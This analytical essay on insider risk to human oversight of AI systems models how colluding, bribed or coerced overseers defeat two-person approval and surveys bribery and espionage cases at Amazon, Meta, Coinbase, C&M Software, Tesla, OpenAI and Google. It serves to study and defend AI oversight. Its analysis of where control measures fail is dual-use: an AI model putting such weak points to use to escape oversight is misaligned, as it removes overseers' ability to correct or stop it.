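The hospital can limit what one radiologist can do by requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. How well this works depends on how many of its overseers might collude. Suppose there are n overseers and each has a chance p of being willing. The binomial formula gives the chance that exactly k of them are willing:

P(exactly k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. It follows that

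P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

P(at least two) = 1 − (1 − p)^n − n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

The table applies this to ten overseers. Nobody knows what share of real overseers would collude, so the 2% and the 5% are both invented. The 5% stands for a department in which everyone shares a grievance.

| Willing overseers needed | Each has a 2% chance | Each has a 5% chance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
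| One | 18.3% | 40.1% | 2.2 times |
| Two | 1.6% | 8.6% | 5.3 times |
| Three | 0.09% | 1.2% | 13 times |

The grievance roughly doubles the risk when one person's approval is enough, but makes it about five times as high when two people have to approve. When p, the chance that any one person is willing, is small, the chance of finding two willing people is roughly proportional to p², so the factor by which the grievance raises p is squared. Under a three-person rule, like the one Russia's nuclear weapons guards follow, it would be cubed.

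A shared grievance therefore removes much of the protection a second approval gives. Requiring one cuts the risk by a factor of 11 in the contented department but by a factor of less than five in the resentful one. The second approval still removes more risk in absolute terms where people are resentful (about 32 percentage points against 17), and the resentful department with two approvals is safer than the contented one with a single approval. Departments with poor morale therefore have more reason to require two-person approval, but less reason to rely on it.

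These figures are the chances that enough people are willing at a single moment. An attack also needs an outsider who wants something. Sagan argues that insider threats are unlikely on any given day but very likely over time (Stanford News, *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, 2017). If the department replaced all its staff every year, the chance of having two willing overseers in at least one year out of ten would be 15% at the lower rate and 59% at the higher one. Real departments keep most of their staff, so the true increase would be smaller.

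### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that each overseer's willingness is independent of the others', which is doubtful if they share a manager. Suppose one department in ten is badly run, and each overseer there has an 11% chance of being willing, compared with 1% elsewhere. The average is still 2%, but the chance that at least two of ten overseers in a randomly chosen department are willing rises to 3.4%, about double the earlier figure. Nearly nine tenths of that chance comes from the badly run departments. The chance that at least one is willing falls slightly, to 15.5%. An organisation that knew only its average would underestimate how easily two-person approval could fail.

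In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) uses jet engines to illustrate two kinds of related failure: an outside cause damages several parts, or the failure of one part makes the next one fail. Similarly, a hated manager affects the whole department, and one willing overseer may talk a colleague into joining, as the American sergeant Robert Lee Johnson did. When failure spreads from one person to another this way, the outsider needs only one willing person to start.

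In June 1984 the government of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, sent forces against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. That October two of her Sikh bodyguards shot and killed her. One was a long-standing favourite of hers and the other was new. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel discussion at Stanford, Sagan describes the second man as the first one's cousin and says the two conspired to be put on duty together. Anyone who had treated the two guards as independent would have badly underestimated the risk.

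Another assumption is that the outsider can tell who is willing. An outsider who can't may approach somebody who reports it. Suppose the outsider tries the overseers in random order, and each unwilling one has a chance r of reporting the approach. If a single approval is enough, the chance of reaching a willing overseer before anyone reports is

p × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q), where q = (1 − p)(1 − r)

With p at 2% and r at 39%, the best reporting rate in MITRE's test with simulated recruitment messages, this chance is 4.9%, compared with 18.3% when reporting is ignored. A grievance could weaken this protection, since Bunn and Sagan write that disgruntled employees are much less likely to report suspicious behaviour. If the grievance raises p to 5% and also cuts reporting to 20% (another invented figure), the chance becomes 19.5%, four times as high. In the original calculation, which ignores reporting,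 the chance only doubles. If an insider volunteers, reporting is no longer an obstacle, because the outsider doesn't have to search.

The formula also assumes that any two overseers can approve together. If the hospital instead requires one approval from each of two separate groups of five, the risk is 0.9% when everyone is at 2% and 5.1% when everyone is at 5%. If only one group has the grievance, the risk is 2.2%, so the second approver should preferably have a different manager. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI developers, requiring a designated custodian to be one of the two people who authorise operations on a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

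That standard also repeats official American advice to rotate these duties. If the hospital picks two of its ten overseers at random for each decision, any given pair comes up once in 45 decisions on average. An outsider relying on one pair is unlikely to get a specific decision, but one who can wait for any decision will eventually succeed. Rotation also fails if staff can choose their partners, as Gandhi's guards managed to.

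Attackers don't always need a willing insider. In 2004, thieves in Northern Ireland took £26 million from the Northern Bank, whose vault would open only if two managers worked together. The thieves kidnapped both managers' families, so they didn't need either man to hold a grievance or accept a bribe, and a survey of staff morale wouldn't have helped the bank. Using p for every kind of attack would therefore be a mistake, because coercion can give an outsider two approvals from two loyal people.

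It is unclear how often insiders act together. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, about 10% of the crimes were insider conspiracies. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, none rated a threat from several insiders as highly credible.

### Sagan's argument that more guards can mean less security

Hiring more overseers adds risk as well as protection if each one might help an attacker. If each has a 2% chance of being willing to do so, going from ten overseers to 20 raises the chance that at least one is willing from 18% to 33%, and the chance that at least two are willing from 1.6% to 6%.

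Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, made a broader argument of this sort about nuclear sites. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at these sites. Sagan warned that this could backfire in three ways. The first is what engineers call a common-mode error, a single fault that disables every component. A second engine keeps an aircraft flying if the first stops, but each extra engine is also one more that could catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, each extra guard is one more person who might help the attackers.

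The next problem is social shirking, in which people do less when they believe others will do the job. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, applies this to checking, using the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of it. Norman suspects the error survived partly because there were so many reviewers, which is plausible but hard to establish from one crash.

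Sagan's last problem is overcompensation. Managers who feel safer take more risks, such as running more dangerous facilities, which cancels out the added safety.

### Replies to Sagan

Several researchers replied to Sagan in the same journal. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, argued that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security, partly because one guard can't necessarily do the whole job, so a second guard is not really a spare. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, thought redundancy's most important effect was making people feel safe. Yellman thought the pitfalls of redundancy were overemphasised.

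The most detailed reply is *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004). Bunn agreed that guards affect one another's performance but pointed out that Sagan's results depend on assumed numbers. In Sagan's shirking example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each added guard. The table shows the results, assuming the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does.

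| Guards | Subtract 15 points per added guard (Sagan) | Multiply by 0.85 (Bunn) | Multiply by 0.95 (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's version has six guards achieving nothing, which is hard to believe. Bunn considered the multiplying versions more plausible, because many sites around the world employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't find them useless. But there were no public data on the real curve, and Bunn suggested collecting some from mock attacks. (Y-12's rigged exercises show one difficulty with that.)

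Bunn added that a larger guard force makes a two-person rule possible. It is also weakened less by a single traitor. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but the same betrayal would barely affect a force of 20.

He also warned that hurried hiring can weaken background checks, longer shifts can tire guards and lower their morale, and a site that is paying for more guards may hold down their pay. Interviews and other evidence suggested that all of this was happening at some American nuclear power plants after 2001. An expansion could therefore create the grievance that makes the added people risky, raising p along with n in the formula.

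Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three problems: infiltration, shirking and overcompensation. When managers could not properly supervise a growing force, infiltration increased and security fell before reaching its target. Neither shirking nor overcompensation alone made security fall, though shirking wasted effort and worsened the damage from infiltration. Security recovered when the capacity to supervise grew with the force. These results depend on Ghaffarzadegan's assumptions, such as that guards are only 55% as effective once there are twice as many as needed. The simulation tests Sagan's reasoning but gives no evidence about real guards.

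Sagan and Bunn later worked together, and Sagan recalled in 2017 that their exchange had made them realise how little good empirical work on insiders there was. Their joint guide keeps a mild form of the original warning, that managers should not assume more guards automatically mean more security. It cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the staff were guards.

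### What carries over to overseers

Overseers differ from guards in ways that help both sides of this argument. Apostolakis's objection is weaker for the hospital because one radiologist can usually do the whole job, so a second is a spare. Bunn's point about absorbing a traitor is weaker too. Guards fight together, but if each radiologist decides her own cases, 19 loyal colleagues do nothing for the patients whose scans go to a disloyal twentieth. But she can't ruin the whole department's work, as an armed traitor might ruin a defence, unless she has access to something all the radiologists share.

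Shirking probably carries over best, because two-person approval depends on the second person checking the request. If a loyal second approver passes half of a colleague's requests unchecked, one willing overseer has an even chance of succeeding alone. With ten overseers, this raises the risk under two-person approval from 1.6% to about 10% in the contented department, and from 8.6% to about 24% in the resentful one. If the second approver always approves without checking, the hospital's risk is the same as under single approval.

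This can happen where people get on well. Norman observes that the most dedicated workers will defeat a security measure that stops them from getting the job done. A radiologist who trusts her colleague and has a full waiting list may sign without looking. Two offices can also rely on each other by mistake. Before Nidal Hasan, an American army major, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, two counterterrorism offices had each wrongly believed that the other was monitoring his emails to a known extremist.

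The hospital would be overcompensating if it let its AI system handle harder cases because two people now approve the sensitive ones. That might be reasonable if the second check works, but the hospital would be relying more on that check just when a grievance could be weakening it.

Requiring a second approval can also be dangerous when speed matters. *Applying the Isabelle Insider Framework to Airplane Security* (2020) compares rules on whether a pilot may be alone in the cockpit. Requiring a second person means a disloyal pilot is never alone, but the door stays open longer whenever someone leaves, and an attacker could use that time. The two-person rule is better only if this added danger is smaller than the danger of leaving a pilot alone. Some German airlines dropped the rule because of the delay.

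For an AI system, the equivalent danger is a slow or blocked shutdown. If one radiologist on duty can stop the system, there is a 2% chance that this person is willing to collude. If two have to agree, there is a 4% chance that at least one is willing to collude and could block the shutdown. At the higher rate, the chances are 5% and almost 10%. Requiring two people to stop the system would therefore give one compromised overseer a veto over the other. It makes more sense to let either of them stop it and to require both to restart it.

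## Cases in which reviewers and support staff were bribed

At Amazon and Meta, outsiders paid staff who could reverse or bypass the results of a largely automated process for suspending accounts or controlling access to them. These cases are the closest precedents for bribing someone who oversees an AI. Two cases from 2025, at Coinbase and C&M Software, are weaker precedents because the people involved were accused of selling data or access, not of overriding an automated process.

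### Amazon's suspended sellers

In *United States v. Rosenberg* (2020), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington charged six people with conspiring to bribe Amazon employees and contractors on behalf of independent merchants who sell on Amazon's marketplace. According to the indictment, Amazon uses algorithms to control much of the marketplace, and both the algorithms and teams of staff can suspend merchants and products. A suspended merchant can appeal, often by submitting a "plan of action" that explains what went wrong and how the merchant will fix it. Authorised staff review these plans and can lift the suspension.

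Like the radiologist, such a reviewer can overturn one result at a time with a tool provided by her employer. It is unclear how many of the suspensions in this case came from an algorithm and how many from a person.

In *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020), prosecutors said the defendants, who worked as consultants to merchants, had paid more than $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon insiders since at least 2017. Some insiders restored product listings by hand, and others approved baseless appeals that they had helped to write. The restored goods included dietary supplements that had drawn safety complaints and household electronics flagged as flammable. Insiders also used their access to suspend competitors of the people who paid them.

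The bribed employees also sold information. Amazon keeps internal notes, called annotations, on why it suspended each merchant. A merchant who bought the note could write an appeal that addressed those reasons, and some merchants also submitted forged invoices. An honest reviewer might then approve the appeal. One bribed employee could therefore damage the epistemic access of honest colleagues. A calculation based only on the number of willing overseers omits this effect.

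The payments were fairly small. EcommerceBytes' *More Details about Consultant's Role in Amazon Bribery Scheme* draws on sentencing papers for Ephraim Rosenberg, one of the consultants. Rosenberg and another defendant discussed a $6,000 bribe for reinstating one merchant, and the employee reinstated the merchant. Between April and December 2018, Rosenberg also made 33 payments totaling $18,650, or about $565 each, to an employee in Seattle for confidential information. A third defendant, Hadis Nuhanovic, paid one insider more than $20,000 over 2017 and 2018, according to the prosecutors' *Amazon seller and consultant sentenced to 20 months in prison*.

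Even the resentful radiologist in the bribery model, with a 5% chance of being caught, wanted $37,500. Her figures were invented, but the model helps explain why a real insider might accept less. Selling an internal note can seem almost harmless, which reduces the seller's moral reluctance, and someone who has sold one without consequences may expect to get away with selling another.

Prosecutors found that restored merchants and products went on to earn more than $100 million in revenue. That figure does not measure losses, since some of the goods may have been safe and some merchants might have won an honest appeal. Rosenberg's lawyers argued that merchants sometimes used the notes to show that Amazon had suspended them by mistake.

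### How the consultants found willing staff

According to the indictment, the consultants used stolen information about employees' identities, roles and contact details, and targeted people whose access would be commercially valuable. It does not mention choosing people who were unhappy.

Former employees acted as go-betweens. Rohit Kadimisetty worked in seller support in Hyderabad, India, until late 2015 and later moved to California. According to IRS (2022), the American tax authority's account of the sentencing, Kadimisetty recruited staff in India, gave them tasks from merchants and negotiated their bribes. Kadimisetty admitted responsibility for $100,000 in bribes. The prosecutors accuse another former seller-support worker of taking bribes while working at Amazon and of paying former colleagues after being dismissed in August 2018.

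Brokers like these make it much easier for an outsider to find staff to bribe. They know what each job involves and can judge which colleagues would keep quiet about an offer. They might also know who resents the company, but these court papers contain no sign that they used such knowledge.

Some insiders may have started selling information before the consultants recruited anyone. Rosenberg's lawyers told the court that Amazon employees had begun selling annotations themselves, and that online services then advertised the annotations openly. The lawyers had an obvious interest in shifting blame to Amazon's staff. Still, the two accounts are compatible, since a few employees could have started the trade on their own and the consultants could have recruited more later.

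### Why dismissals did not end the Amazon scheme

Amazon dismissed several of Kadimisetty's contacts in 2018, and he left the scheme late that year. After Amazon fired one of the conspirators, Nuhanovic recruited and bribed more employees. The charges cover July 2017 to September 2020. Amazon (2020) said it had supported the lengthy investigation, and a statement quoted by EcommerceBytes mentions systems for detecting suspicious behaviour, but neither explains what first exposed the scheme.

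All five defendants based in the United States pleaded guilty. Nuhanovic received 20 months in prison, Joseph Nilsen 18 months and Kadimisetty 10 months, while Rosenberg and Kristen Leccese received probation with home confinement, according to the IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023). The defendant in India was still a fugitive at the time.

These papers contain little about why the insiders took the money. The judge told Nuhanovic that he could find no reason for his conduct other than greed, but Nuhanovic paid bribes rather than taking them. The clearest resentment in the case came from outsiders. Rosenberg's lawyers described desperate merchants whose automated suspension notices contained too little information for a proper appeal. Amazon had suspended Rosenberg's own shop in 2015, when it was his family's only substantial source of income.

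This is a defence lawyer's argument for a lighter sentence, but it points to another way an organisation's failings can invite an attack. If an automated system makes damaging decisions and the appeals process doesn't work, people will pay someone inside to fix the problem, even if that insider isn't unhappy.

### Meta's account recovery tool

People who lose access to a Facebook or Instagram account normally use a largely automated recovery process. Meta, which owns both, also had a shortcut called Oops (Online Operations), intended for people its employees knew. Oops handled about 50,000 requests in 2020, according to techyes' *Meta allegedly fired contractors employees oops account recovery abuse* (2022).

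In November 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors over the previous year for improperly taking over accounts. According to Circuit Magazine, some of the workers had allegedly accepted thousands of dollars from outside hackers. Circuit also reported that some of those fired were contract security guards at Meta's buildings who had access to the tool used to take over the accounts.

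The guards' access may be the most instructive part of the case because it shows that a company can restrict its formal review team and still let people with quite different jobs bypass the same automated control. If 1,000 people at Meta had access to such a tool and one in 1,000 would take a bribe (both figures are invented), there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them would accept. This uses the same formula that gave 18% for ten radiologists at a rate of 2%. With that many people, even a very contented workforce is likely to include someone an outsider can bribe.

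Engadget's *Meta reportedly fired staff for hijacking Facebook and Instagram accounts* reports that companies also charged social media users for access to insiders who would retrieve their accounts.

The evidence is weaker than in the Amazon case because it comes from internal documents and unnamed sources rather than guilty pleas. The figure of two dozen also includes people whom Meta did not accuse of taking bribes. It's unclear how long the misuse lasted, how many accounts it affected and how Meta discovered it. Those involved were reportedly fired or disciplined, but the reports don't show whether they resented their employer.

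### Coinbase's support contractors

In May 2025, Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange, told financial regulators that an outsider had apparently paid several contractors or employees in overseas support jobs to collect customer data (Coinbase, 2025). The staff could see this data because they needed it for their work. The data included names, addresses, identity documents and account balances, but no passwords, and the staff had no access to customers' money.

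The attackers used the data to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) linked the attack to a loose network of young English-speaking hackers and to support agents at TaskUs in Indore, India. More than 69,000 customers were affected. Coinbase first estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million, and Fortune (2025) later reported that Coinbase had recorded $307 million in expenses.

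In this case, the insiders and outsiders plausibly did more harm together than either group could have alone. The agents could read the records but couldn't move any money, and the hackers would have been much less convincing without the records. However, nobody can know how much the hackers would have achieved without insiders, and the agents exercised no power over an automated decision.

The amount the agents earned from the thefts is disputed. Weiss (2025), in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*, describes a lawsuit by customers against TaskUs. The lawsuit alleges that the thefts ran from September 2024 to January 2025, that the hackers paid $200 for each photograph of customer data, and that one agent sometimes took as many as 200 photographs in a day. TaskUs rejects the allegations.

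The price of $200 per photograph seems too high to apply to every photograph, since 200 photographs would have brought in $40,000 in a single day. Agents reportedly earned $500 to $700 a month, so that would have been roughly five to seven years' pay, and a much smaller sum would still have been tempting.

The scale of the collusion is just as uncertain. The lawsuit alleges that two agents recruited colleagues and that team leaders took part. TaskUs says it found only two thieves. It dismissed 226 people in Indore in January 2025, nearly all of whom had stolen nothing if its count is right.

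In the months before May, Coinbase's monitoring detected staff opening records without a business need, and the company dismissed them. It concluded that the incidents were part of a single campaign only after the attackers emailed a demand for $20 million on 11 May. Coinbase refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for information, as it announced in *Protecting Our Customers* (2025). Police in India arrested a former support agent that December, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

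A security investigator told Weiss and Roberts that low wages made such agents easier to bribe, but that doesn't mean the agents resented their pay. Their wages, though low by American standards, were higher than India's economic output per person, and the reports don't mention any complaints about pay. An outsider's offer depends on what the data is worth to criminals abroad, so it can easily exceed the value of a good local job, even for an agent with no grievance.

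### A login at C&M Software

C&M Software connects Brazilian financial institutions to the central bank so that they can use PIX, the country's instant payment system. In July 2025, police in São Paulo arrested one of the company's employees, a 48-year-old junior developer. According to the police, he said he had sold his login to hackers who had approached him earlier that year. *Hackers Meet Brazilian IT Tech Outside Bar* (Stahie, 2025) reports that they approached him outside a bar.

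CyberInsider reports alleged payments of 5,000 reais for the login and 10,000 for further technical work, about $2,700 in all. The hackers then made fraudulent transfers. Police told the Associated Press that a single institution had lost about $100 million and that total losses could be higher (Jamaica Gleaner, 2025). CyberInsider puts the total at 800 million reais, or about $140 million, from six institutions.

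If the police account is right, the insider received about one real for every 36,000 stolen from the first institution alone. Insiders can evidently sell access for far less than it is worth to the buyer, particularly if they don't know the plan. The authorities later froze about half of that institution's loss and identified at least four other suspects, according to OODA Loop's *Police in Brazil Arrest a Suspect Over $100M Banking Hack*.

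C&M blames social engineering, while the police say the employee sold his login. Both accounts could be partly true, since he might not have understood what the hackers would do with it. But his second payment was for active help, which makes complete innocence harder to believe.

He had recently changed careers, and shortly before his arrest he wrote online that he was "eager to start over". The post doesn't sound resentful, but people are often more cheerful about their careers in public than in private. The reports don't establish that he had money trouble, though a junior salary at 48 might suggest it.

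### The Tesla employee who reported an offer

In the summer of 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, offered an employee at Tesla's factory in Nevada $1 million to plant malicious software on the company's network. Kriuchkov's associates planned to steal data and demand a ransom for it. The employee told Tesla, which alerted the FBI, and agents monitored later meetings. The FBI arrested Kriuchkov that August, a few weeks after he first approached the employee. He pleaded guilty in 2021 and was sentenced to the time he had already spent in custody, about ten months.

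The Tesla employee was offered about 370 times what the C&M employee allegedly accepted. The size of a bribe alone is therefore a poor guide to whether somebody will take it. The Tesla employee may have had a stronger conscience, a greater fear of being caught, or doubts that the money would ever arrive. Nothing public indicates how he felt about his job, so we can't conclude from this case that contentment protected Tesla. He protected the company by reporting the offer instead of just declining it.

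### Money and grievances compared

| Case | What the insider could do | Money offered or paid | Low pay or debt | Evidence of a grievance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Lift suspensions, approve appeals, read internal notes | More than $100,000 among at least ten insiders | Not reported | Not reported for staff |
| Meta | Get round the usual account recovery process | Thousands of dollars in some cases | Not reported | Not reported |
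| Coinbase | Read customer records | $200 a photograph (alleged) | Pay of $500 to $700 a month | Not reported |
| C&M Software | Give access to payment systems | About $2,700 (alleged) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Tesla (refused) | Plant malicious software | $1 million offered | Not reported | Not reported |

The last column is weak evidence that grievances were absent. As with CERT's cases, court papers may leave them out, and companies have little reason to publicise complaints about themselves. The sample is also tiny. If half of all bribed staff had a grievance, and reports always mentioned it, four unrelated cases of bribery would still have a one in 16 chance of containing none.

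These cases count against the stronger claim that outsiders must know of a grievance to find someone to bribe. Prosecutors in the Amazon case described a search for people with useful access, and the bribed staff at Coinbase had access to the records the hackers wanted. It is not known whether resentment made those people more likely to accept, because, as in the espionage cases, there is no record of who refused.

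### Criminal advertisements for insiders

Some criminals advertise for insiders instead of searching for them. In 2021 the ransomware gang LockBit publicly offered insiders millions of dollars for access to their employers' networks. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's data until it pays. The security firm Hitachi ID published a survey of 100 large North American companies in January 2022, in which 65% of respondents said criminals had approached them or their employees for help with a ransomware attack.

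That figure is old, and it measures approaches, which could include mass emails that everyone ignored, rather than how many people accepted. Hitachi ID also sold products that restrict staff access, so it had an interest in a high number. Still, the figure suggests that such offers had become fairly common at large companies.

Security companies that monitor criminal forums also count posts about insiders, but these counts are even harder to interpret. A gang may publish the same advertisement in dozens of places. Some posts are only discussion, and others come from swindlers with no insider to offer or from investigators posing as criminals. A count may also rise only because the company has started monitoring more forums.

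Suppose a company counts 10,000 posts in a year. If half are discussion and each genuine advertisement appears 20 times, there are 250 separate advertisements. If one in 50 of those leads to a working insider, the posts produced five recruits. If one in five does, they produced 50. The post count is the same in both cases, so only information about what happened after the advertisements appeared could show which figure is right.

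Counting posts also misses recruitment that happens without a post. Kadimisetty found staff through contacts from an old job, and the lawsuit against TaskUs alleges that agents recruited their colleagues. The C&M employee allegedly met his recruiters in the street. An organisation that watches forums for its own name could easily overlook all three cases.

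## Espionage and approaches to staff at AI companies

AI companies hold research, software and plans that competitors and foreign governments want. Most known criminal cases against their staff are about taking such secrets. The most recent began in October 2026 at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It has not come to trial, so nearly everything reported about it is an allegation or a defence lawyer's reply.

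### The recording device at OpenAI

On 9 October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. *OpenAI bugging case comes to court* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that executives discussed sensitive information in the room, sometimes with government officials. The engineer worked on the product team, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*, and OpenAI dismissed him the day he was arrested.

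Bhutia writes in *Espionage Comes For AI* that OpenAI's security team found the listening device plugged into a television. Officials described the incident as an effort to capture conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* that prosecutors also accuse the engineer of photographing confidential files and uploading files to an online storage service.

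The engineer faces a much narrower charge than the headlines imply, a single count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). The reports mention no espionage charge, and Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) notes that the complaint does not allege spying.

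The court at first kept the engineer in jail. At a hearing on 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse feared that the engineer would leave the country and never return. On 24 November, Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The engineer must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

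This was the latest reported ruling as of early December 2026. It concerned bail and did not settle whether he planted the device. But it means prosecutors had not persuaded the judge that there was a spying case to consider, even though they had searched his home and begun to examine his phone.

### The alleged job approach

The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026) describes an October court filing in which prosecutors said that the engineer had frequently exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently four days before his arrest. The royal allegedly told him about a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, tried several times to recruit him for it, and wrote in May 2026 that the country needed him more than the United States did. He replied "100", which prosecutors read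 as agreement.

The royal also allegedly asked him when he would leave OpenAI. He said he would stay until his stock vested, meaning until he had worked there long enough to keep the shares that were part of his pay.

All of this describes a job offer, which AI engineers often get. None of the reported messages contains a request for him to record anyone or take anything with him. The two sides also explain his travel plans differently.

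| Prosecutors | Defence |
|---|---|
| He booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October for himself, his wife and their baby son | He meant to return after his paternity leave, and 96 of the 138 flight bookings in his email since January 2021 were one-way |
| The Saudi government first paid for his wife's and son's tickets, and a Saudi military official rebooked them after a cancellation | The official is his wife's brother-in-law |
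| His wife told the FBI that she and the baby were moving back permanently | She left because of a visa problem and plans to return |

On the defence's figure, the one-way ticket is weak evidence that he was fleeing. If he buys one-way tickets for about 70% of the trips he returns from, and would certainly have bought one to flee, the ticket makes the odds that he was fleeing only about 1.4 times as high (1 ÷ 0.70). However, the 138 bookings cover every kind of trip, and a flight to another continent with a three-month-old may not be typical.

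The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay whatever bail the court set, which Tse found "problematic". A government might make such an offer to protect a source, or because it is generous to citizens in trouble abroad. The court did not have to decide which motive applied, because the engineer had to put up half of the bond and three old friends guaranteed the rest.

### An outside pull without a reported grievance

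If the allegations are true, the engineer had useful access, an influential person abroad wanted to hire him, and there was an attempt to collect secrets. The allegations don't mention a grievance against OpenAI. His lawyer said he was "proud" to work there (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). His base salary was $385,000.

A defence lawyer would naturally present a client as contented. The prosecutors argued in their filing that he might flee, so they had reason to discuss his ties abroad but little reason to discuss how he felt about his manager. The case therefore illustrates an alleged route that doesn't need a grievance, but it doesn't prove that he had none.

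Røseth thinks good recruiters make people feel valued. If the engineer felt overlooked, being told that his country needed him could have had that effect. The message could equally have appealed to his loyalty, a common motive among the recent American spies in Herbig's data.

The engineer joined OpenAI around July 2025, so if the messages ran throughout that year, they began before he had access to anything there. That would fit an existing acquaintance better than a recruiter who chose him for his access. Bhutia describes links between the engineer and both a network of Saudi technology professionals and a Riyadh investment firm with a prince among its partners, but adds that none of this proves he acted for a government.

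It is also unclear whether he would count as a recruited insider or a volunteer. He would be neither if he never meant the recordings for anyone in Saudi Arabia. The royal allegedly approached him about a job, so if he then decided by himself to bring secrets along, he would be a recruit for the job and a volunteer for the theft. The reverse happened with Robert Lee Johnson, an American sergeant who volunteered only to defect and was then recruited to spy.

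Nothing in the reports suggests that the engineer oversaw an AI system or tried to change how anyone monitored one. Recording a meeting doesn't alter an AI system or its controls. The recording might help someone plan a later attack on human oversight by revealing who makes which decisions, but so might plenty of other information.

### What a job offer does to the price of a bribe

In the bribery model, an outside offer can matter as much as a grievance. An equally good job elsewhere reduces W, the value of keeping the present job, to zero, even if the insider is no unhappier at work. If the new job is in a country that won't extradite her, and she gets there in time, she also avoids the penalty F. Prosecutors told the court that Saudi Arabia has no extradition treaty with the United States.

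The table applies this to the contented radiologist, using the same invented sums as before.

| Her situation | Threshold at a 50% chance of being caught | Threshold at a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| No outside offer | $400,000 | $175,000 |
| An equally good job elsewhere | $300,000 | $165,000 |
| An equally good job beyond the reach of the courts | $150,000 | $150,000 |

At a 50% chance of being caught, the contented radiologist with a safe job waiting abroad would take a smaller bribe than her resentful colleague without an offer, who wanted $195,000. At a 5% chance, the resentful colleague would take the smaller bribe, because he or she wanted only $37,500. A job offer removes the fear of losing a good position and going to prison, which matters most when detection is likely. It doesn't reduce moral reluctance, which is the only deterrent left in the bottom row.

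Unvested stock has the opposite effect. If dismissal would cost an overseer $1 million in shares, her threshold rises by $500,000 at a 50% chance of being caught and by $50,000 at a 5% chance. This protection ends when the shares vest. Until then, the shares also keep staff at the company who would rather leave. According to prosecutors, a man who agreed that another country needed him more stayed at OpenAI because of his stock and kept all his access.

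### Secrets, false identities and pressure on staff

In March 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against a Google engineer for moving AI trade secrets to his personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese AI companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Bhutia overlooks this case in calling the OpenAI case the first publicly recorded instance of someone caught spying inside a prominent AI firm. The Google indictment, like the OpenAI filing, described an outside opportunity and valuable information, and the Department's announcement did not present the engineer as an employee with a grievance.

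A case at Twitter, which was not an AI company, shows what prosecutors allege when they think they can prove that staff worked for a foreign state. In 2019 they charged two former employees and a third man with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*. They said the employees had looked up private information about certain users, including critics of the Saudi government, and passed it to Saudi officials. They also accused one of the employees, Ahmad Abouammo, of giving the FBI false documents about payments from an official. A jury returned its verdict on him in August 2022, and a court resentenced him in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. The reported allegations against the OpenAI engineer do not so far include being paid for information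 or passing it to an official.

Other outsiders have targeted staff in ways that don't depend on anyone's willingness. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that a Russian faces charges of stalking employees of Palantir, an American data-analysis company that works for military and intelligence agencies. Stalking can be a way to gather information about people or to frighten them. If the aim was to frighten them, the relevant condition is self-control, and satisfied staff would be no safer than dissatisfied staff.

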